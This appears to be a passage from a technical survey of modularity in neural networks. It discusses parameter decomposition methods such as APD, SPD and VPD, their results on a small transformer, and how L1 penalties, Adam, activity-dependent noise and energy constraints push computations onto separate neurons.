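1. The components add up to the weights: Σ *P*_c = θ. Matching the network's outputs would not be enough, because different weights can give the same outputs.
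2. Few components are necessary for any one input, so Σ *g*_c(*x*) is small.
3. Each component is simple. One measure is its total rank, Σ rank(*P*_c,l), where *P*_c,l is the part of the component in weight matrix *l*. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions along which it reads its input.
4. The unnecessary components can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly. If we multiply each component by a mask *m*_c, the output stays about the same for every choice of masks between *g*_c(*x*) and 1:

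*f*(*x*; Σ *m*_c*P*_c) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ)

Without the last requirement, a lookup table would qualify as a decomposition. It would have one component for each training example, with weights that produce the right output for that example and no other. Each component would have an importance of 1 on its own example and 0 elsewhere, and a leftover component, with an importance of 0 everywhere, would make the components sum to the network's weights. Only one component would be necessary per input, and removing all the others at once would do no harm, but the components wouldn't explain how the network works. The fourth requirement excludes them because leaving some of the other components in place would spoil the output.

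This is the same danger as with the unrestricted maps of Sutter and colleagues, which could treat every input as a special case.

Under the fourth requirement, two components that push the output in opposite directions by the same amount both count as important, because removing only one changes the output, even though removing both does not. This seems to conflict with the test that unused weights should not count. But if the cancelling weights belong to the same matrix, a decomposition can often put them in a single component, which is then unimportant.

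### The two-path network in weight space

The rotated two-path network splits into two components. One contains the weights from *x*₁ to both hidden units and from both hidden units to *y*₁, and the other contains the rest. Unlike weight masks, components can also separate the paths if there is a second mixed hidden layer. Suppose this layer copies the first, so that the matrix between them has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. We can write it as a sum:

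| | From *h*₁ to *h*₁′ | From *h*₂ to *h*₁′ | From *h*₁ to *h*₂′ | From *h*₂ to *h*₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Second path | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row passes on only *x*₁, which the hidden units represent along the direction (0.707, 0.707). The second passes on only *x*₂, which they represent along (−0.707, 0.707). Each path contains half of every weight of 1, and each weight of 0 is the sum of two nonzero parts, one from each path, that cancel.

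The same kind of split exists in any hidden basis. If the basis changes and the neighbouring weights are adjusted to compensate, each component is transformed separately, so the new components add up to the new weights and keep their ranks and effects. The requirements therefore pass the first test for a definition of modularity, at least for basis changes between linear maps. The training procedures pass it less fully, because they penalize squared differences between the weights and the sum of the components, and these depend on the scale of the hidden units.

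Whether the method would find this split depends on the data. Suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each nonzero on 10 per cent of inputs, independently, and that the network has one hidden layer. With one component per path, an average of 0.2 components are necessary per input. With a single component for the whole network, the average is 0.19, because both inputs are sometimes nonzero at once. Counting only components would therefore favour leaving the network undivided. Counting ranks favours the split, because the single component has rank 2 in each of two matrices, for an average of 0.19 × 4 = 0.76, while each path has rank 1 in each matrix, for an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

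If both inputs are always nonzero, the requirements no longer favour dividing the network into two paths, even though the network itself is unchanged. The single component has a rank of 4 on every input, and so do the two paths together. A division into the sum and difference of the inputs does equally well.

### From whole vectors to rank-one pieces

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network using only the sum of the *k* components with the highest estimates as its weights, and trains the components to reproduce the original output. Other terms in the training objective push the components to add up to θ and penalise the singular values of the active ones, as a substitute for penalising their rank.

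Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose parts they knew in advance. One stored features in superposition, one computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and one spread such functions over several layers. APD found the right components in all three, with small errors.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) described why APD would not work on larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The user has to choose *k* without knowing how many components an input requires, and APD recovers the right parts only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients can also poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

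Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ Σ *U*_c*V*_cᵀ

A subcomponent measures how far its input extends along one direction, *V*_c, and writes the result along another, *U*_c. Specifying a subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

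SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with ablations. A small trained network predicts the importance of each subcomponent on each input. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be scaled anywhere from fully removed to fully present. The masked network must still reproduce the original output. A penalty on the importances, Σ |*g*_c|ᵖ, keeps the method from assigning high importance to every subcomponent, and nobody has to choose *k*.

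SPD recovered the known parts in all the networks used to test APD. It also worked on two harder networks where APD had failed in practice. One was a version of the superposition network with an extra matrix that copies the hidden layer, much like the middle matrix in the two-path example.

### Searching for the worst ablation

The fourth requirement covers every case, but random masks test only the average case and may never include a few harmful combinations among thousands of subcomponents. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found such combinations in decompositions trained only with random masks (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, April 2026). Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an optimiser to find the most damaging masks, then trains the subcomponents against these as well as random ones.

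The search needs limits, because a perfect search would reject decompositions that seem correct. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add interference of 0.001 to an output, with random signs. The total is typically about 0.1. An optimiser that removes every negative contribution leaves a total of about 5, which could change the output completely. The evaluation has to use the same mask settings for a whole batch of texts, which makes such accidents harder to exploit. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

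VPD also fixes a flaw in how SPD measures simplicity. A single rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated functions, for example one when its input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. The penalty on importance doesn't discourage this, because one subcomponent that is necessary for 500 tokens gets the same penalty as two that are necessary for 250 each. VPD therefore adds a penalty of *n* log₂(1 + *n*), which grows slightly faster than the number of uses, *n*. This penalty is about 4,480 for the single subcomponent and 3,990 for the pair, which favours splitting the single subcomponent in two.

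Finally, VPD keeps the difference between each original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents as an extra piece, so the parts add up exactly to the weights. The importance of this extra piece is always zero, so the network must work without it.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a large collection of text. They decomposed all its matrices except those that turn tokens into vectors and back, which left 24 matrices with about 28 million parameters. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of those still in use, about 2 per cent, had any causal importance at a given token.

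The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place, without the extra difference pieces. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Subcomponents in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
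| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss is higher when all the supposedly unimportant pieces are removed than when random masks leave part of each in place. These pieces must therefore still contribute something, so the count of 205 pieces per token only approximates what the model uses.

The adversarial results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree, to measure how far the masked model's predictions moved from the original's. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can therefore severely distort the model's output, so the decomposition doesn't fully meet the fourth requirement.

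### Comparison with transcoders

VPD reconstructed the model with fewer active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's activations. This comparison was partly unfair because VPD is trained on the model's final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a consistent advantage. One set of transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

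But these transcoders worked only in the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when given those activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received activations already altered by the transcoders before it. Others were trained on the altered activations and did badly on the original ones. They had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each layer does. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting.

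The fourth requirement should also prevent feature splitting. Suppose VPD used one subcomponent for a country in news and another for the same country in recipes. If each were large enough to produce the full output alone, leaving both in place would make the output nearly twice as large as it should be. If each produced half the output, both would be necessary, so splitting would not reduce the number of subcomponents needed.

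To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available from half the usual number to four times as many. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew almost as fast as the dictionary. When they compared small decompositions with large ones, 57 per cent of the features in a transcoder dictionary of 4,000 had more than one close match in a dictionary of 32,000. The corresponding figure for VPD was 2.7 per cent.

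The second result is weaker than it looks. Two parts counted as a match only if the directions they write to had a similarity above 0.5. Even between two VPD runs of the same size, the average similarity between a subcomponent and its closest counterpart was 0.48. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match, which would leave few that could have more than one. The steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

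### Attention computations that cross heads

Researchers often treat the attention head as a natural unit. Each head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from the current and earlier ones, and a higher score means more attention. Decomposing the query and key matrices splits each score exactly into a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

score = Σ (strength of query *c*) × (match between *c* and *c*′) × (strength of key *c*′)

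The match depends on the head and on the distance between the two tokens. This can show whether one pair works through several heads.

In the second of the model's four layers, VPD found that the function of attending to recent tokens belongs to a pair of subcomponents, one query and one key, whose match is strongest at short distances in several heads. The query subcomponent is necessary on 97 per cent of tokens and the key subcomponent on almost 100 per cent. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had almost no effect on average attention. One head in the layer gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so someone studying heads one at a time would call it the "previous token head" and miss that the same pair acts in other heads.

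Another query subcomponent responds to linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there are". It works mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second. It interacts mainly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one that responds most strongly to "there", and together they detect these phrases. The detection is crude, since it sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

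These examples also show that a subcomponent can have several functions. The query subcomponent for recent tokens also combines with another subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, to direct attention to the last boundary in the text. Dividing the weights removes the need to assign a whole head to one function, but this query subcomponent has two functions, so it can't be assigned to just one either.

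### Six pieces or 150?

A set of subcomponents can be enough to produce an answer without being all that the network uses. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. Their first search, without an adversary, found six, which form two paths. One carries the femaleness of "princess" forward to the next token, and the other identifies "lost" as a verb that a pronoun may follow.

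With only these six subcomponents in place, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, higher than in the full model, which is already a warning sign. When an optimiser chose which of the other subcomponents to leave in place, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six produce "her" but do not suppress the paths that lead to other words.

When the search included the adversary, it found a set of 150 subcomponents, but even this set kept the probability at only 0.443 under attack. The set for the matching sentence about a prince had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the first set at the same positions.

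Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers learn masks without an adversary, as Csordás and colleagues did with their weight masks. Inverting the masks offers some protection, but it tests only one combination of the remaining weights.

### Changing one piece by hand

Editing a subcomponent gives a different kind of causal evidence. If the subcomponent has a specific function, the edit should change that function and little else. Six subcomponents in one matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the direction that one of the six writes to with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

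Bushnaq and colleagues compared this hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small change to a matrix from examples. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit but other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The hand edit required no training examples, but finding the subcomponent had required decomposing the whole model. They say they picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. The edit shows that some subcomponents have separable effects, but not how common such subcomponents are.

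Other subcomponents are less specific. One on the path from "princess" to "her" responds to women's names and words about women, but also to scientific text. When tested on picking out the one example that did not belong, a language model did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder features, once weak importances were left out.

### Modules as parts that take turns

Bushnaq and colleagues take modularity to mean that a network has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. They assume that typical networks are modular in this sense, since otherwise the method would have nothing to find. This definition requires that only a few parts work at a time, which is different from requiring that little information passes between parts.

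If the mixing network's inputs are rarely nonzero, it divides into two components, one for each input, and each component writes to both outputs. The average rank in use is 0.4, the same as in the two-path network, so the two networks are equally modular by the count of necessary parts. However, only the two-path network keeps its outputs separate, which can be seen from where the components write but not from the count.

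The fourth requirement guarantees a kind of independence, because unnecessary components that can take any value without changing the output can't be interfering with the necessary ones. But it doesn't limit how much the necessary components affect one another, so the 205 subcomponents used on a token might interact a great deal.

This definition works poorly for parts that are always active. Two separate functions that the network uses on every token would be like the two paths whose inputs are never zero, and the definition would give no reason to keep them apart. The query and key subcomponents for recent tokens are nearly always necessary, so the case for separating them from other functions that are always in use is weaker than the case for separating the emoticon subcomponents.

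### Grouping the pieces by description length

A subcomponent lies within a single matrix, so a module that spans several layers has to be a group of them. APD trained whole components directly. SPD left the grouping to the researchers, who knew the right answer in their test networks. VPD comes with an explicit method, which looks for the grouping that gives the shortest description of what the network uses. The cost of a grouping is

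*L* = Σ *s*ᵢ(log₂ *k* + α*r*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of groups, *r*ᵢ is the total rank of group *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the number of tokens on which at least one of its members is important. The first term is the number of bits needed to name a group, and the second represents the length of its contents. The constant α sets the balance between them.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits, and two of them are single subcomponents that are each important on 100 tokens. Separately they cost 200 × (10 + α) = 2,000 + 200α. The cost of merging them depends on how often they are important together, if we ignore the tiny change in *k*:

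| Tokens in common | Cost after merging | When merging helps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 + 200α | Always |
| 50 | 1,500 + 300α | If α is below 5 |
| 0 | 2,000 + 400α | Never |

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time, usually choosing one of the mergers that give the lowest objective value. Some randomness helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor grouping. Once only one group is left, it goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective. A larger α gives smaller groups, so the method can describe modules within modules.

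The choice of α also determines whether the trivial division, with the whole network in one module, gives the shortest description. Naming the only group takes no bits, so this division has a description length of zero when α = 0. In the language model, the description length per token is about 205 × (13.3 + α) with every subcomponent on its own, and 9,972α with a single group. The single group gives the shorter description whenever α is below about 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues did not search carefully for the best value of α, and seldom used the groups because most subcomponents made sense individually.

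Some groups look like modules that span layers. One contains a subcomponent in the second layer and two in the third, all of which respond mainly to opening angle brackets. The model uses them to predict that a bracket will need closing.

However, the method groups parts that are important at the same time, whether or not they interact. If ducks and their shadows usually appear together, it could merge the two separate counting paths in the duck network. It can also miss parts that interact, because it only compares importance at the same token. The query for linking verbs acts at "is", while its partner acts at "it", so the method could fail to group them.

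### Scale, settings and the question of whether the parts exist

VPD required a large apparatus even for a model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The network that predicts the importances has eight layers and a width of 2,048. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Applying VPD to a larger model would probably require a larger predictor and a more thorough search for harmful masks.

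The results also depend on settings that have no obviously right value. Bushnaq and colleagues usually have to adjust six of them for a new model, including two learning rates and the penalty on importance. If that penalty is too strong, the decomposition no longer reproduces the model, and if it is too weak, too many subcomponents are active at once. The number of subcomponents active on each token therefore depends partly on the penalty the researchers choose.

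Importance also depends on the training text. Two functions that always occur together in that text may end up in one part, even if other texts would separate them. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model for a narrower set of texts to save effort, but the parts found for one set may differ from those found for another.

A baseline would help in judging the sparsity. An untrained language model makes nearly the same predictions whatever the text, so removing most of its weights might have little effect. It would then seem to use very few parts per token, although it has learned nothing. A low number of parts per token is evidence of modules only when the network does something that requires its weights.

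To test whether the decomposition would find the same parts again, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it from different random starting points and compared each part with its closest match in the other runs. A similarity of 1 means the two parts are identical.

| What they compared | Average similarity to the best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read from | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written to | 0.48 |
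| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |

Before training, the values for VPD were 0.13 for each kind of direction and 0.01 for whole matrices. Training therefore makes the runs more similar, but they remain far from identical. Ordinary transcoders are much more consistent, although this doesn't show that they describe what the network does.

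Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions rather than one correct set of parts. They would regard components that met all the requirements as strong candidates for a network's real mechanisms, but note that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. If they don't, a claim about modules could still describe a property that all good decompositions of a network share, such as how few parts the network needs for each input.

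## Training pressures that act on individual neurons

Changes of basis, dictionaries and weight components are ways to look for modules that don't line up with neurons. But some parts of training act on neurons or weights one at a time. If such a pressure is strong enough, it can push each computation onto its own neurons, and then a group of neurons is the right unit for defining modules.

### Which pressures single out the axes

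One way to sort the pressures is to apply each to the two-path network before and after rotating its hidden layer by 45 degrees. If the loss is the same, the pressure favors neither version.

| Pressure | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights (L2) | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 4 | 5.66 |
| Extra squared error from noise of variance σ² in each hidden unit | 2σ² | 2σ² |

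An L1 penalty favours the neuron axes. An L2 penalty does not, and neither does noise of a fixed strength, which spreads equally in every direction. Activation functions such as the ReLU have preferred axes, unlike linear maps.

The optimiser can also treat the axes differently from other directions. Adam, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On its first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate, η, regardless of the gradient's size.

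Suppose the error falls with a slope of 1 along one weight's axis and 0.1 along another's. Plain gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first axis as along the second. Adam moves η along both, which is a diagonal step. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the slopes become 0.64 and 0.78, and Adam moves η along each new axis. In the original coordinates, that is a step of 1.41η along the first axis and none along the second. Adam's two steps point 45 degrees apart even though the error function is the same, whereas gradient descent would take the same step in both cases.

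Adam's per-coordinate updates matter most in the residual stream. Once the normalization gains are folded into the weights, the residual stream can be rotated, with matching changes to the weights, without changing the network's function. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so training can still treat the axes differently. This does not establish that any axis holds a single feature, or that groups of axes form modules.

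### When separate neurons are cheapest

The clearest theoretical result on this question concerns neurons that cannot have negative activity. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, study a linear network that encodes several variables, *s*, in the activities of its neurons, *z*, and recovers them exactly:

*z* = *W*_in *s* + *b*_in, *s* = *W*_out *z* + *b*_out, *z* ≥ 0

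There are more neurons than variables. Among all the networks that satisfy these conditions, the best is the one that minimises

average of ‖*z*‖² + λ(‖*W*_in‖² + ‖*W*_out‖²)

The first term is the energy the neurons use, and the second penalises squared weights. The representation is modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable. An earlier version of the work, *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), describes the modules as disjoint groups of neurons that each encode one variable. The theorem is thus about neurons, and does not cover subspaces that are not aligned with them.

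Since activities can't be negative, a neuron needs a constant shift large enough to keep its lowest value at zero. A neuron that adds two variables needs a smaller shift if the two are never at their lowest together, because one then partly compensates for the other.

To state the condition exactly, subtract each variable's average and, where necessary, flip its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best representation is modular if and only if, for every set of weights *w* that mixes two or more variables,

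(min *w*·*s*)² + Σ *w*ⱼ*w*ₖ⟨*s*ⱼ*s*ₖ⟩ > Σ (*w*ⱼ min *s*ⱼ)²

The minima are over the data, the angle brackets denote an average, and the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different variables. On the left, the squared minimum is the square of the shift a mixed neuron needs, and the other term corrects for correlations. The right-hand side is the penalty for the shifts if each variable had its own neuron. The constant λ does not appear, so the answer does not depend on how heavily training penalises the weights.

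The two-path network gives a small case on each side of the condition, if we add the shifts and take them away again at the output. A hidden unit's energy is its variance plus the square of its shift. The table gives the total for the two units:

| Possible values of (*x*₁, *x*₂) | One variable per unit | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| (±1, ±1), all four equally likely | 4 | 6 |
| (±1, ±1), with equal signs 80 per cent of the time | 4 | 6 |
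| (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), all four equally likely | 3 | 2 |

The squared weights are the same in every row, so only the energy determines whether separate or mixed neurons are better. In the second row the variables are strongly correlated, but separate neurons are still better because every combination of extreme values occurs. In the third row the variables are uncorrelated, but mixing is better because when one is at an extreme the other is zero. With *w* = (1, 1), the condition becomes 4 > 2 in the first row and 1 > 2 in the third.

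Dorrell and colleagues also give a geometric form of the test, which compares the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every point, with an ellipse calculated from the variables' minima and correlations. The representation is modular if the ellipse fits inside the hull. In the first and third rows, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not the diamond. In one experiment, deleting a single data point changed the best representation from modular to mixed.

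The diamond also shows that whether neurons are mixed depends on the choice of variables. It becomes a square when rotated by 45 degrees, so the neurons that mix *x*₁ and *x*₂, the variables the network has to output, each encode one of two other variables, *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁.

The energy penalty also affects polysemantic neurons. Suppose two features are 1 when present and 0 when absent. When both are present, a neuron that responds equally to both has an activity of 2 and a penalty of 4, while two separate neurons would have a total penalty of 2. But if the features never occur together, as might be true of cats and cars, the penalty is the same for a shared neuron as for separate ones, so it does not favor separating them.

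### Does the theorem hold up in trained networks?

Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea on nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. One network had 25 hidden ReLU units, and its input was a 9 × 9 image with a single bright pixel. It had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and the pixel's position within that region. With penalties on activities and weights, the hidden layer split into two groups of neurons, one for the region and one for the position. Without the constraints, the neurons responded to both.

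They then removed some combinations of the two answers from the training data. Removing combinations at a corner of the range, where both answers were extreme, made the neurons mixed. Removing the diagonal or adding correlations had much less effect, even when it created as much statistical dependence between the answers. Removing a single corner point did not mix the neurons, so the linear theory's sharp threshold held only as a trend in this experiment.

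Recurrent networks followed a similar rule when they had to produce two waves. If one frequency is twice the other, the slower wave is at its lowest when the faster one is at its highest. A neuron that adds a little of the faster wave therefore needs a smaller shift, and the networks mixed the two waves within neurons. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, they used separate neurons for each wave. Dorrell and colleagues prove both results for linear networks. They also found separate neurons for ratios such as 3 to 2, but have only a partial proof for that case.

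In another test, a linear recurrent network had to track its own position and its displacement from a reward. The neurons for position and reward stayed separate if some rooms had rewards in random places, even when the other rooms always had rewards in one of two fixed places. They became mixed only when every room had rewards in one of the two fixed places.

A related simulation shows that neurons can look mixed even when each encodes only one object. The network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated. An observer who knew of only two would see the third object's neurons respond to both, because the positions are correlated, and might call those neurons polysemantic.

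Within its setting, the theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition, but it describes the best solution, which training may not find. Because the theorem requires perfect recovery of the variables, a very rare combination of their values can determine whether the best solution mixes them. When Dorrell and colleagues gave one corner of a square a probability of 0.01 and allowed some error, the network ignored that corner and mixed the variables. If the penalty is on the sum of activities instead of the sum of their squares, some mixed representations may be as good as modular ones.

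The theorem assumes more neurons than variables, so it does not cover superposition. Its definition of a module is functional and concerns a single layer, so the hidden layer of the mixing network would count as modular.

### Noise that grows with activity

A second line of evidence comes from wiring. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, each output a different nonlinear function of one input. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, with adjacent layers fully connected. A modular solution would have four separate paths, but a network can also mix the inputs and separate them later.

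During training they added random noise to each neuron, with variance

σ²|*h*|^α

where *h* is the neuron's activity and σ was 0.1. If α is 0, the noise has a fixed strength. If α is 1, its variance grows in proportion to activity, as in a Poisson process, which is a rough model of how biological neurons fire. If α is 2, its standard deviation does.

To count modules, they compared the incoming weights of every pair of neurons in a layer, ignoring signs, and built a matrix called a graph Laplacian from the similarities. Its number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups of neurons that share no inputs. With α at 1 or 2, four eigenvalues were close to zero and the rest close to 1, which indicates four separate paths. With α at 0, there was no such gap between the eigenvalues.

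The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer. The noise adds an average squared error of

σ² Σ *W*ᵢⱼ²|*h*ⱼ|^α

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight from hidden neuron *j* to output *i*. If α is 0, this is just an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights, which rotation leaves unchanged. Otherwise the cost depends on how active each neuron is, and so on the axes.

The noise does not always favour separate paths. In the two-path network with inputs of ±1 and α = 1, the added error is 2σ² before the rotation and 1.41σ² after it, so the noise favours mixing. If only one input is active at a time, the added error is σ² before the rotation and 1.41σ² after it, so the noise favours separate paths. Qian and colleagues likewise found modules in a linear network with α = 1 when only one input at a time was nonzero. With α = 2, a linear network without biases stayed mixed. The added error in that case depends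 only on the sizes of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which are the same in both versions of the two-path network.

The same formula, summed over layers, can be used as a penalty instead of adding noise. This penalty produced four modules without any randomness, while an ordinary L2 penalty produced none. Penalising activity alone also produced modules but left some neurons permanently inactive. Dropout produced modules too, since the variance it adds grows with the square of a neuron's activity. Lange and colleagues found higher *Q* with dropout, accompanied by redundancy, but redundancy explains the modules here less fully because they match four functions known in advance.

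Another experiment tested whether the penalty could find the right basis when the inputs did not supply it. The task required rotating two of the four inputs by 45 degrees before applying the nonlinear functions. The network did this rotation in its first layer, which had three modules, and used four separate paths from then on. When the rotation came after the functions, the paths stayed separate until the last layer. The penalty therefore moved each function onto its own neurons wherever the task allowed.

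These are structural results, and the groups are unusually clear. Neurons that share no inputs also still share none after we rescale them. But the tasks were small and perfectly divisible, and the data needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of functions. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs examples with similar values for all the other inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate that if one function needs 10 examples, four need about 40,000 and eight about 800 million.

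The negative results are weaker evidence because the modularity measure is based only on how neurons are wired. Tanh networks scored as less modular than ReLU networks, but the measure would miss subspaces like those that Saha and colleagues found in tanh networks. A network trained with fixed-strength noise could therefore still contain four separate computations in a rotated basis.

### Penalties that remove weights

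An L1 penalty is lower for the unrotated two-path network than for the rotated one, but training with L1 has had mixed results in practice. The L1-trained networks of Filan and colleagues were much harder to divide than their shuffled versions. Qian and colleagues found that L1 made connections sparse but not modular, though their modularity measure becomes unstable when most weights are gone.

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) reports a more favourable result using a different definition. The paper's main network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons and received two seven-bit numbers, *a* and *b*. It had to compute *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*), with a separate set of outputs for each.

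The units in this study are single weights. For each task, the researchers measured how much removing a weight changed that task's outputs, and selected roughly the top quarter of the weights in each matrix. A score, *M*, gives the extent to which the selected weights matter to only one task. It is 0 if they all matter equally to all five, and 1 if each matters to just one. These are the median scores at the end of training, over 30 runs:

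| Strength of the L1 penalty | *M*, last hidden weight matrix |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 |
| 1 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.883 |
| 10 | 0.874 |

The matrix nearest the input remained much less specialised, so the tasks still shared their early computation. With both coefficients set to 5, an L2 penalty gave lower scores in the deeper matrices than L1 did. However, at the same coefficient, L2 shrinks small weights less strongly than L1 does.

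The researchers also kept only the weights selected for one task. The network still performed that task well and did worse on the others. The drop on the other tasks is weak causal evidence, because the procedure largely guarantees it. Output weights that serve another task have no effect on the chosen one, so the method deletes them, and the other outputs then receive only constants. Those outputs would fail even if all five tasks shared every hidden neuron.

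The scores for the hidden weights are better evidence, but they have a related limitation. A weight in the last hidden matrix can matter only to the tasks that its neuron feeds. If the penalty leaves each of these neurons connected to one set of outputs, *M* will be high for that matrix regardless of what happens in earlier layers.

Shi and colleagues also fed the output of the extracted addition part into the extracted multiplication part. Without retraining, the chained parts computed *a*(*a* + *b*) about as accurately as the full network did at the stronger penalties. Each part is therefore enough to compute its function. But the parts ran one after another as separate networks, so the experiment does not establish that the original network combines them this way. The accompanying proof gives conditions under which an L1 penalty recovers the right weights for each task in a linear model.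 It applies to a trained network only as far as a linear approximation holds.

The groups can also be fixed in advance. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divided layers of an image classifier into blocks of neurons and let only the most active block run on each image. Related classes, such as kinds of dog, came to use the same block about three times as often as chance would predict. This shows that predefined blocks can learn to specialise when only one runs at a time, but it does not show where training would have put the boundaries between them.

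### Overlap before any learning

All these networks are small, and most were trained with an added pressure towards separate neurons. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) describes an encouraging result for language models trained in the usual way. Han and colleagues examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they found the 0.1 per cent of neurons that seemed to contribute most, and replaced those neurons' activity with activity from a contrasting prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on tasks of the same broad kind, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 2.5 per cent on tasks of other kinds. This is causal evidence that some functions are concentrated in groups of neurons, although it covers only a small part of each model.

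Li and Li asked when such groups form. They trained Pythia-410M, a model with 98,304 feed-forward neurons, from random weights and examined it at every step. Each of their 14 tasks used pairs of prompts that differed in one place and required different continuations. To estimate a neuron's contribution, they multiplied the change in its activity between the two prompts by the gradient of the model's preference for one continuation. They compared the top 1 per cent of neurons for each task.

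Two tasks involved matching a noun to the word before it, one with regular plurals and the other with irregular plurals. Before training, the tasks shared 15.3 per cent of their top neurons, whereas two random sets would share 1 per cent. Li and Li prefer a baseline of 4.2 per cent, the average overlap with a similar task that puts an adjective before the noun. The initial overlap was 3.6 times that baseline. During training, the overlap rose in two sudden jumps, around steps 19 and 80 in one run, and reached 53 to 61 per cent.

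An untrained model has learned nothing about plurals, so the initial overlap must come from the prompts and the architecture. First-layer neurons may explain it, since none of the top neurons for the task with the adjective were in that layer. In Pythia, the first layer's feed-forward neurons receive only the current token. If the two prompts in a pair differ in "this" or "these" but end in the same adjective, those neurons respond identically at the last position and cannot score. In the two tasks without an adjective, the prompts end in the word that differs, so the same first-layer neurons can score highly for both. This explanation is incomplete unless the two prompts in a pair received different random words, because a random word in the adjective's place did not have the same effect.

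The definition here is functional, and the evidence is preliminary because it comes from two runs of one model, over at most 165 steps, without ablations. Even so, the result suggests that researchers who measure overlap only in a finished model could mistake some of the structure in their prompts for something the model had learned. The later rise in overlap is better evidence of learning, because overlap more than tripled while the prompts stayed the same.

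### When training has no such pressure

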